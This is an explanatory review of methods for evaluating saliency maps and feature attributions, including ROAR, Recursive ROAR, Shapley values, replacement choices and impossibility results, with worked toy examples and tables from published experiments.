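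Keeping 17 words preserves much of the original sentence among the random words, but keeping only 6 leaves mostly strings of unrelated words, very different from real news. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez kept the right model but brought back the distribution shift that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain.

The term "data interpretability" also slightly overstates what ROAR measures. The retrained models can use only the information that their design and training allow, so ROAR doesn't measure the information in the data itself. Hase and Shen summarise the criticism more accurately when they say that ROAR scores depend heavily on whether the task is still solvable after the removal.

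Even people who accept the case for retraining sometimes describe ROAR in terms of the data. Issue 101 of the Alignment Newsletter (May 2020), a digest of AI alignment research, says that retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Its summary, which Hase and Shen reprint, says the saliency method is meant to find "the most important features in the dataset".

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, make the same distinction between the tests but use both. They write that a same-model removal test measures the particular model, while ROAR is more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. They wanted maps that explain why a network chose one class over another specific class, such as 0 rather than 6. To get these maps, they replaced the usual black baseline with a generated image of the other class that resembles the input as closely as possible.

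On MNIST, they report both tests for ten combinations of saliency method and baseline. These are the areas over the two removal curves, where a larger number is better, with each combination's rank in brackets:

| Method and baseline | Same-model test | ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, generated | 1.263 (1) | 0.249 (6) |
| Integrated Gradients, many training images | 1.130 (2) | 0.211 (7) |
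| Occlusion, generated | 1.114 (3) | 0.327 (1) |
| Integrated Gradients, nearest training image | 1.098 (4) | 0.295 (3) |
| Occlusion, nearest training image | 1.019 (5) | 0.303 (2) |
| DeepLIFT, generated | 0.992 (6) | 0.293 (5) |
| DeepLIFT, nearest training image | 0.933 (7) | 0.294 (4) |
| Integrated Gradients, black | 0.889 (8) | 0.176 (10) |
| Occlusion, black | 0.877 (9) | 0.196 (9) |
| DeepLIFT, black | 0.859 (10) | 0.209 (8) |

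Occlusion replaces one pixel at a time and records the change in the output. DeepLIFT passes the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline back through the network.

The three maps with a black baseline rank last in both tests, but the others rank differently. The two best combinations in the same-model test come sixth and seventh in ROAR, and the rank correlation between the tests over all ten is about 0.5. The difference between reliance and informativeness may not explain all of this, because the tests also differ in other ways. The same-model test tracks the gap between two class scores and can be affected by distribution shift, while the ROAR test trains a new classifier for each pair of digits and measures its accuracy. Still, a researcher who reported only one test would recommend a different method depending on which test it was.

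### The questions that Cai and colleagues separate

Cai and colleagues write that ROAR tests whether a saliency method identifies "all task-relevant features". They would rather test whether it identifies "influential features for model decisions".

They write the assumption behind ROAR in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures in bits how much a set of features tells us about the label $y$. If $N$ is the set of all features and $S$ the set that the map marks as most important, ROAR expects that

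$$I(N; y) \gg 0 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \tilde I(N \setminus S;\, y) \approx 0,$$

where the tilde stands for the information that is left after the removal. In words, the features are informative at the start, and once the important ones are gone, almost no information should remain.

In the two-feature example, identifying the label takes 1 bit of information. A and B together provide 0.64 bits. Removing B, as the map indicates, leaves A, which still provides 0.53 bits. ROAR's expectation therefore fails badly even though the map is correct. Cai and colleagues call what is left residual information and trace it to several sources, including relevant features that the model fails to use, as in this example, and redundant features that it does not need.

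Their remedy is to keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest before retraining, as in KAR. They argue that this relaxes the assumption that the model and the data agree, and shifts the focus towards the model's behaviour. A map now only has to find a set of features that supports good predictions, rather than everything useful for the task.

This relaxes the assumption but doesn't remove it. In the example, a model trained only on B, the feature the correct map keeps, is right 80% of the time, while one trained only on A, the feature the wrong map keeps, is right 90% of the time. Higher accuracy means a better score when we keep the top features, so the wrong map scores better again. Both maps pass a weaker test, which requires a model trained only on the marked feature to be at least as accurate as the original. As long as the score is the accuracy of a newly trained model, the map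 that marks the more informative feature will tend to score better, whether we remove that feature or keep it. Cai and colleagues also propose versions that only fine-tune the original model, which ties the score more closely to the model that the map explains.

### How well the defence of ROAR holds up

Hooker and colleagues defend ROAR by arguing that if accuracy drops after inputs are removed, those inputs were "very likely" informative to the original model. The two-feature example doesn't refute this, because removing either feature and retraining doesn't lower accuracy. The original model is right 80% of the time, and the retrained model is right 80% of the time without A and 90% without B.

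But ROAR ranks saliency methods, and its ranking is valid only if this claim is true and accuracy also falls further for the better map. Hooker and colleagues recommend comparing the drop with that from random removal, and in the example this comparison favours the wrong map, 80% against 85%.

They also offer two explanations for cases where accuracy doesn't drop: the model didn't rely on the removed input, or another feature contains the same information. Neither explanation fits the removal of B, because the model depended on B completely, and A is a different and better clue that the model hadn't used. They suggest measuring at several levels of removal to detect redundant features, but that doesn't help here. Once both features are removed, accuracy is 50% for both maps, so the only level that separates the maps ranks them in the wrong order.

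A drop in accuracy may not mean that the original model used the removed feature, because training runs can settle on different features. Suppose four runs in five produce a model that uses feature A, and we are explaining the model from the fifth run, which uses B. ROAR first measures the average accuracy of newly trained models on unaltered data, here 88%. If a saliency map wrongly marks A as important, ROAR removes A, every new model has to use B, and accuracy falls to 80%. By Hooker and colleagues' argument, this drop means A was very likely informative to the original model, even though that model uses B.

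"Very likely" therefore describes the typical result of training. How far it applies to one model depends on how much the runs agree. Hooker and colleagues train five networks for each condition to make sure that accuracy varies little between runs, but similar accuracy doesn't show that the networks use the same pixels. If features A and B were each right 90% of the time, every run would have the same accuracy, whichever feature it used.

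Another NeurIPS reviewer suggested a more direct check, which was to train two identical networks from different random seeds and compare their importance scores. The reviewer thought that a saliency method that gave very different scores for the two networks would be inconsistent. This assumes that the two networks rely on the same features. If they don't, a faithful method should give different scores, and the difference would be a reason to doubt the defence of ROAR rather than the saliency method. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing what each network relies on.

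Retraining does support some conclusions about the original model. If new networks do very badly on the remaining pixels, those pixels alone contain little that such a network can use. With only the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared ranked lowest, new networks got about 11% of ImageNet images right. The original network, which is right about 77% of the time, can't have got most of its correct answers from that tenth alone. It may still have used those pixels together with others, because a feature that is useless by itself can help a model cancel noise in another, as $x_3$ did in the three-feature example.

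High accuracy after retraining is much weaker evidence than low accuracy about which pixels the original network used. New networks did well with only the tenth of pixels that plain gradients ranked lowest, so those pixels contain plenty of information, but we don't know whether the original network used it. The ROAR paper became well known for its conclusion against the base methods, which rests on high accuracy and is therefore less well founded than its conclusion in favour of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

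### The advice to mask ignored inputs

Hooker and colleagues advise masking the inputs that a model is known to ignore before retraining, and in the two-feature example this makes ROAR rank the maps correctly. The original model ignores A, so we set A to 0 in all the data. If we then remove B, as the correct map suggests, a new model has no information to use and its accuracy is 50%. If we instead remove A, as the wrong map suggests, accuracy stays at 80%.

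But to follow the advice, we had to know that the model ignores A. If we know which features a model ignores, we already have much of the information a saliency map is meant to provide, and we can check the map against it without retraining.

We also can't take the list of ignored features from the map itself, because a correct map and a wrong one would then both get a perfect score. The correct map gives A no importance, so we would mask A and then remove B, which leaves 50% accuracy. Accuracy would also fall to 50% with the wrong map, which gives B no importance, because we would mask B and then remove A.

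For some models, it is easy to list the ignored inputs. A linear model trained with an L1 penalty ignores the inputs whose weights are zero, and a decision tree ignores every feature on which it never splits. Saliency maps are also least needed for these models. Two of the NeurIPS reviewers found the advice confusing, and one of them asked whether an L1 penalty on the weights counts as feature selection. In a deep network, an L1 penalty usually doesn't select pixels, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image.

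Hooker and colleagues consider deep networks exempt because every pixel can contribute to the output. But a pixel's connection to the output may have almost no effect. The network that relies only on the corner patches still has nonzero weights through which the strokes of the digit could affect the output, so inspecting the weights would not show that the strokes are ignored. ROAR's result depends on how well a new network can use the strokes, and it could use them much better than the old one did.

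We can also find ignored inputs by changing each input and checking whether the original model's output changes. In the example, changing A has no effect, so the model ignores A. Once this same-model removal test has identified the ignored features, retraining adds no information about which features the original model relies on.

### When informativeness is what we want to know

Many people are not particularly interested in the existing model. A hospital that predicts a disease from twenty blood tests may want to know which tests it can stop ordering. It will train a new model on the remaining tests anyway, so it needs to know how accurate that model will be. In the two-feature example, the right advice is to keep A and drop B, even though the current model depends entirely on B. Ranking A above B is therefore correct for this purpose, although it was wrong as a saliency map.

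This task is called feature selection, and retraining has long been part of it. In recursive feature elimination, one trains a model, removes the features that seem least useful, trains again on the rest, and repeats. Hooker and colleagues describe this procedure as related to ROAR, but note that it estimates importance, whereas ROAR evaluates estimates from other methods. Recursive feature elimination also doesn't scale to images, since removing one pixel at a time from a 224 by 224 picture would require about 50,000 rounds of training.

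The same question comes up when someone wants to hide information. Before a hospital releases medical scans with identifying marks blurred out, it should check whether a new model trained on the blurred scans can still identify the patients. If a model trained on the original scans fails on the blurred ones, that is only weak evidence that the patients can't be identified.

Statisticians use a more formal measure, leave-one-covariate-out importance, which Lei and colleagues proposed in 2018. A covariate is an input variable. They fit a prediction rule $\hat\mu$ with all the variables, fit it again from scratch without variable $j$ to get $\hat\mu_{-j}$, and compare the errors on data that neither fit has used:

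$$\Delta_j = |Y - \hat\mu_{-j}(X)| - |Y - \hat\mu(X)|$$

If $\Delta_j$ is usually above zero, adding variable $j$ to the other variables improves the predictions of this fitting procedure. Because the comparison uses fresh data, one can compute a confidence interval for the typical value of $\Delta_j$ without assuming that the model is correct.

If two variables are exact copies, removing either one and retraining will show an importance of about zero, since the model can use the other. This is a problem for a saliency benchmark, because the original model may depend heavily on one of the copies, but it is useful to someone deciding which variables to collect, because one of them is unnecessary.

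The effect of leaving out a feature also depends on how we measure error. If we count wrong labels in the two-feature example, leaving out A raises the error rate by 10 percentage points and leaving out B doesn't change it. If we measure the best predictor's remaining uncertainty about the label, leaving out A adds 0.36 bits and leaving out B adds 0.10 bits. B never changes the best guess, but it does affect how confident we should be in that guess, which might well matter to a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient at once or order another test.

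Leave-one-covariate-out importance removes the same variable, such as blood pressure, from every case, so the result measures that variable's importance. ROAR removes different pixels from each image, in an order set by an existing network. A ROAR score measures only how well a ranking identifies informative pixels, so it is seldom the most direct way to learn what is informative in the data.

Scientists who want to learn about the world from a trained model have the opposite problem from users of ROAR. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) warns that tools for explaining a model show the training data and the process that generated it only through the model's "narrow, often distorting lens". A perfectly faithful map of the two-feature model gives A a score of zero. A researcher who took that score as a fact about the world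 would discard the better of the two predictors. They could discover the mistake by training a new model without B.

A retrained model also has limits as a source of knowledge about the data. Another kind of model might succeed with the same inputs even if the retrained one fails. When the retrained model does succeed, the feature it used predicts the label but need not cause it, just as a fever chart can predict an infection very well without causing it.

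## The case that "what drove this decision" has several answers

The question "what drove this decision?" can have several correct answers, even for a model that fits on one line. This is true even if we agree to explain one trained model, rather than its training procedure or the task. The critics of ROAR want a benchmark to measure how much the original model relied on each part of an input, which treats reliance as a single quantity. If reliance can be defined in several correct ways, no benchmark can measure it until someone chooses a definition.

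### One function, several scores

Imagine a network that outputs "cow" when it sees at least one of two black sheep. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first sheep is visible and 0 if it isn't, and let $x_2$ do the same for the second sheep. The model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2.$$

Both sheep are in the photograph, so the input is $(1,1)$ and the output is 1. The baseline is an empty field, $(0,0)$, with output 0. With only one sheep, the output is still 1. We know exactly how this model works, so any disagreement about the scores must come from differences in the question being asked.

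If we remove the first sheep and leave the second, the output changes by $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 0$. The same holds for the second sheep, so neither seems to matter. If we keep only one sheep, the output is $f(1,0) = f(0,1) = 1$, so either one seems to be enough. The gradient at $(1,1)$ is 0 for both inputs, since $\partial f/\partial x_1 = 1 - x_2$ and $\partial f/\partial x_2 = 1 - x_1$.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the rise in the output. We start from the baseline, add the inputs one at a time, and record how much each raises the output when it arrives. The score is the average over all orders of arrival:

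$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. Adding the first sheep raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the second changes nothing. Each sheep is first in half of the orders, so each gets ½.

Integrated Gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ the gradient for each input is $1 - \alpha$, and $\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = ½$.

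The table compares these results with those for another model, $x_1 x_2$, which outputs "cow" only when both sheep are present. Each number applies to either sheep.

| Question | At least one sheep | Both sheep |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output change if we alter this input slightly? (gradient) | 0 | 1 |
| How far does the output fall if we remove only this sheep? | 0 | 1 |
| What is the output if we keep only this sheep? | 1 | 0 |
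| What does this sheep add on average, over the orders of arrival? (Shapley) | ½ | ½ |
| What does it add if both sheep appear gradually, at the same rate? (Integrated Gradients) | ½ | ½ |

In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) use small rule-based models of film reviews to show that two models can work in opposite ways but have the same Shapley values. One model gives a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the output is 0.7, and the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". A user can't tell from these values whether the model needed both words or only one.

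Another approach is to look for a minimal sufficient subset, a set of words that preserves the output and from which we can't drop any word. For this review, it is "nice" alone. But if "nice" had been missing, "good" would have raised the output to 0.6, so "good" arguably deserves some credit too. In another review, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good". "Nice" isn't in that subset, yet its Shapley value is about three times that of "very". Camburu and colleagues conclude that each kind of explanation can be correct, and that researchers should say which kind they want.

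Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the sheep the same scores, but this is weak evidence that ½ is the true importance. Both methods treat interchangeable inputs alike and make the scores add up to the change in the output, so they have to give each sheep half. They can disagree when the inputs differ. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $(5, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_2$, which sets the minimum. Shapley values, by the formula above, give ½ to each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are present. The paper gives 2.5 and −1.5 instead, which are the scores if an absent input is left out of the minimum rather than set to 0. Sundararajan and Najmi didn't think either method was obviously better here.

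Choosing a different method wouldn't solve this problem, because two numbers can't describe this model. For scores to add up to the model's output for every combination of sheep, each sheep needs a score of 1. Those scores add up to 2, but the model outputs 1 when both sheep are present, so we would need a third score of −1 for the pair. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result, that scores for single features fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead.

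### Keeping and removing in practice

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two removal measures for text. *ERASER* is a collection of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let $m(x)_j$ be the model's probability for the class $j$ that it predicts, and let $r$ be the set of words that an explanation marks. Then

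$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

High comprehensiveness is good, and so is low sufficiency, which means that removing the unmarked words barely affected the model's prediction. For a method that scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues compute both measures for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average the results. They note that the idea resembles ROAR, except that they reuse the existing model. Sufficiency similarly resembles KAR without the retraining.

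If the model needs only one sheep in the sheep photograph, an explanation that marks only the first sheep has a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible score, and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible score. An explanation that marks both sheep does well on both measures. So an explanation scores well on comprehensiveness by listing all the evidence, but it needs only one sufficient piece to score well on sufficiency.

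The difference also appears in real models. These are the results for FEVER, a set of claims that the model must check against source texts:

| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Gradient | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 |

LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on many altered copies of the input. Attention weights are numbers the network itself uses to combine information from different words. Gradients do better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, where they do worse than random scores. The same reversal occurs on five of the seven datasets. LIME does best on both measures here, so the choice of measure doesn't always matter. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim that these are the best measures, and they call measuring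 faithfulness an open problem.

### True to the model or true to the data

All these calculations also need a rule for what happens to an absent feature. In the sheep example it becomes 0. For tables of data, such as medical records, researchers often compare a case with the average case instead, and fill in absent features with values from the data. They can do this in two ways:

$$v_{\text{indep}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

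Here $x_S$ are the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the absent features. Independent replacement draws the absent features from the data without regard to the known values, while conditional replacement draws them from their distribution given those values. If we know that a patient is two years old, independent replacement may give the patient an adult's weight, but conditional replacement will give a toddler's.

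Suppose each sheep appears in half of all photographs, independently of the other, and the first sheep always wears a red collar. A third input, $x_3$, records whether the collar is present, but the model ignores it. The average output over all photographs is ¾, so the scores for a photograph with both sheep must add up to ¼.

| Replacement | First sheep | Second sheep | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|
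| Independent | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

With conditional replacement, knowing that the collar is present tells us that the first sheep is there, so the expected output rises from ¾ to 1. Any of the three inputs has this effect if it is added first, so they share the credit equally, even though the model never uses the collar.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the simplest case, a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ where $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$ and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. With conditional replacement, the Shapley value of the unused input $x_2$ is $x_1/2 - 1/4$, which is never zero. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake about causes. They distinguish a feature of the real object from the number entered into the program. The two features may always go together in the world,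 but we can still enter a different number for one and leave the other alone. The entered numbers cause the output, so we should use independent replacement to answer questions about the program.

This went against the theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package for estimating Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, defined its scores by conditional replacement and used independent replacement as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was right and that other researchers were wrong to try to "improve" it.

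Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used three of the ten variables, but conditional replacement also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They also point out that when no two patients share an exact value on any variable, knowing one value identifies the patient. Whichever variable comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over the possible orders gives every variable the same score, whatever the model does. Smoothing the data helps, but nobody knows how much smoothing is right. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a particular feature.

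Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, see a use for such scores. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Conditional replacement still gave body mass index some credit, because body mass index correlates with the features in the model. They suggest that this could help show whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its makers left out, though they add that a simple correlation analysis could too. They also mention the main objection to independent replacement, which is that it runs the model on impossible cases, like the two-year-old with an adult's weight.

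Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between independent and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. For each borrower, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement. In a second experiment, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They found more of those 40 genes with the ranking from conditional replacement.

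The loan result was inevitable. In a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and average values $\mu_i$, the Shapley value under independent replacement is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. This is exactly how much the model's output falls when we set feature $i$ to its average, so the test scored the method on the quantity it computes. The gene experiment was meant to find the genes behind the response, whether or not the model used them. Chen and colleagues got results similar to those of the conditional calculation by using independent replacement on a different model, trained to spread its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

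Independent replacement can be matched with reliance, but conditional replacement is a poor match for informativeness. The earlier model always outputs feature B and ignores feature A, even though A predicts the label better. When both features are +1, independent replacement gives B a score of 1 and A a score of 0, while conditional replacement gives B 0.76 and A 0.24. A receives that credit only because it helps to predict B, and it still ranks below B, whereas ROAR ranks A first. Conditional replacement doesn't retrain the model, so it addresses a third question, which is how informative each feature is about this model's output.

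A third kind of replacement accounts for causes in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) sets the known features by intervention and lets the effects spread to the features they influence. In the copied-input example, the unused $x_2$ gets credit if it causes $x_1$ in the world, but none if a common cause produces both. Computing the scores therefore requires knowing why the features are correlated. The choice between the first two kinds of replacement is still disputed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it "a source of controversy" and reports its results under both.

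### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from saliency scores alone. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application, and the applicant has to decide from the scores whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output. Specificity is the chance of a correct decision if the output would rise, and sensitivity is the chance if it would fall, each for the least favourable model. Guessing without the scores gives a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to 1, such as ½ each for a coin toss.

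The main theorem says that, under certain conditions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so the scores can't guarantee anything better than guessing. The conditions are:

- The method is complete (its scores add up to the change from the baseline output) and linear, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.
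- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. A black picture is usually far enough from any photograph.
- The possible models include ones that combine any given behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise-linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Two models with a single input show why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. One model is $f(x) = x$. The other rises as $3x$ up to $x = ½$ and then falls as $2 - x$. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both models. But near the input, the first model's output rises with $x$ and the second's falls. Completeness ties the score to the total change in output between the baseline and the input, while the applicant asked about the effect of a small step. In the sheep example, too, Integrated Gradients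 gives each input a score of ½ at a point where a slight change in either has no effect.

Some uses of Shapley values depend on the kind of inference that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival results, but a value near zero doesn't guarantee this.

The theorem limits what users can infer from the scores of any method that meets its two requirements, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. People sometimes describe it too broadly, as Sarpong and Commey do when they summarise it as saying that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It is also a worst-case result over all the models that a network could represent, and training may rarely produce the worst cases.

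Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at average performance as well. They proved that for a very simple family of models, $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time, under a mild condition on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They asked which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by running the model on altered inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images, perhaps partly because the features were single pixels, which seldom have much effect on the output.

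The theorem leaves several things possible. If the model is linear, all the usual methods describe it correctly. The gradient answers questions about sufficiently small changes perfectly. And anyone who can run the model can answer many questions directly. Suppose that the output changes at most $L$ times as fast as a feature, and we want to know whether it ever moves by $\varepsilon$ while the feature varies over a range $\delta$. We run the model at $n$ random points in the range. This test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

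$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, a 1% change in the output and a 5% change in the feature, five runs are enough for a probability above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features, and a whole photograph would need too many to be practical. They conclude that researchers should first define the task exactly and then look for a method that solves it.

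### Stating the intervention and the contrast

We can answer the charge that the question is underspecified by specifying it more fully. Janzing and colleagues say that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once we say what the input should have been instead. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make this explicit in their formula for sufficiency, where they write the altered input as $\mathrm{Replace}(x, e)$, with $e$ marking the features to keep. They argue that there is then no ambiguity about why a given trained model's confidence fell, because replacing the features changed the prediction. The question then has a definite answer, though the fall may not tell us what we wanted to know.

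Recent definitions of explanation specify the comparison. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which deals with simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, separates "why this output?" from "why not another?". An abductive explanation answers the first question with a smallest set of features that, if kept fixed, guarantees the output. A contrastive explanation answers the second with a smallest set of features that, if changed, can alter the output. The model that needs at least one sheep has two abductive explanations, one for each sheep, and one contrastive explanation, which is both sheep together. For the model that needs both sheep, it is the other way round. These explanations therefore distinguish the two models, even though their Shapley values are the same.

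*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines importance as the probability that a stated change produces a stated alternative output, either for one input or for a group of inputs. In our photograph, the probability that removing the first sheep stops the model from outputting "cow" is 0. Over all photographs that contain the first sheep, the probability is ½, because the second sheep is missing from half of them. Both numbers are correct, and to use the definition we have to specify whether we mean this photograph or the whole group.

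Other recent definitions concern the world rather than the model. *CAS* (2026) contrasts the usual target of an explanation, $f(x) - f_{\text{base}}$, with the effect of an action on a real outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y(a_1) - Y(a_0) \mid X = x\big]$$

$Y(a_1)$ is the outcome if someone takes the action, and $Y(a_0)$ is the outcome if nobody does. A feature that predicts the outcome without causing it may matter greatly to the model, even though changing that feature in the world would not affect the outcome. *CAS* calls its score meaningful only for a declared set of interventions and under standard causal assumptions. *FADO* (2026) likewise ranks features by how changing them would affect the outcome, and trains a network to estimate these effects from tabular data. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also uses a causal graph, but only to explain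 how the model's output for one input differs from its average output. A benchmark for one of these targets would not be useful for evaluating the others.

Stating the intervention leaves open which one to choose. A farmer who wants to know whether moving one sheep would correct the label should remove that sheep and look at the output. An engineer who wants to find everything that can trigger the wrong label needs a method that lists both sheep. Sarpong and Commey conclude that we can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only if both use the same baseline, the same replacement and otherwise the same definition.

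The definitions also agree on more than the first table suggests. With a fixed baseline, the collar scores 0 on all five questions there, because the model ignores it. In a deletion test, the output drops to 0 after the second removal if the map ranks both sheep above the collar, but only after the third if it ranks the collar first or second. A benchmark can therefore detect a map that credits something the model never uses, even if it doesn't settle how to divide the credit between the sheep.

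## What moves a retraining score besides the model's reliance

Researchers usually take a good ROAR score as evidence about the original model. Kim and colleagues, for example, tested their version of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10. When they removed half of the pixels in the order their maps ranked them, the accuracy of new networks fell to about 30%, lower than with any rival method. They concluded that their maps most accurately identify the features essential to the model's decisions.

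This conclusion follows only if the new networks' accuracy depends mainly on how well the maps describe the old network. At least four other things affect that accuracy. Several parts of an input may contain the same information, parts with negative scores may remain after the removal, some mask shapes do more damage than others, and the mask itself may reveal the class.

### Redundant parts

A film review often contains several words that would each reveal the verdict on their own. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a model relies on "great". A correct map ranks "great" first, so ROAR replaces it with a mask token, a symbol for a missing word. A model retrained on the masked reviews can still predict the verdict from "liked", so accuracy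 hardly changes. ROAR may not mask "liked" until much later, because the original model didn't need it and a correct map gives it a low score.

Madsen and colleagues therefore draw conclusions from ordinary ROAR in one direction only. Accuracy significantly below the curve for random removal shows that the saliency method is faithful to some degree, but any other result is inconclusive, because the dataset may be redundant. To settle such cases they recompute the maps as they go, as Hooker and colleagues had advised for decision stumps:

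1. Train a model on the full texts and compute a saliency map for each text.
2. Mask the top 10% of the words in each text.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and use it to compute new maps.
4. Mask another 10% according to the new maps, leave the earlier masks in place, and repeat until no words are left.

In the example, the second model relies on "liked", so a faithful method now marks "liked" and the second round removes it. Madsen and colleagues call the procedure Recursive ROAR. They summarise each curve in one number:

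$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

Here $r$ is the share of words masked, $p(r)$ is the model's performance when those words are selected using the maps, and $b(r)$ is its performance when they are selected at random. A method scores 0% if it does no better than random selection, 100% if its first removal destroys all the useful information, and below 0% if it does worse than random selection.

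They tested four saliency methods on eight text datasets with two kinds of model. One was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, with an attention layer on top. The other was RoBERTa, a transformer that had already learned from a large body of text. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
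|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 (questions about artificial stories) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method is best for every model and dataset. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients was the worst of the four methods for the BiLSTM and the best for RoBERTa. Its score of −27.9 on bAbI-3 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −77 to −10. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method in general, and that Integrated Gradients is rarely worth the extra computation, since it takes about 50 times as much as a plain gradient.

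Redundancy affected the scores in these tests. The Diabetes records average about 2,200 tokens and repeat a great deal. On these records, plain gradients did not beat random masking for either model with ordinary ROAR, but they did with Recursive ROAR. Step size matters too. When Madsen and colleagues removed about 30 words that the gradient maps had selected in a single step, RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 was 65%. It fell to 30% after only 10 words when they removed words one at a time and recomputed the maps after each. Two laboratories could therefore get different scores for the same saliency method by choosing different step sizes.

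Only the first round of maps describes the original model. The second round describes a model trained on texts with a tenth of the words missing, and by the fifth round 40% are missing. A good score shows that the saliency method works well over a series of models. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the retraining, they can evaluate a method for a model architecture but not for "a specific model instance". Such an evaluation is more useful to someone choosing a method for future projects than to a judge with one prediction and one map.

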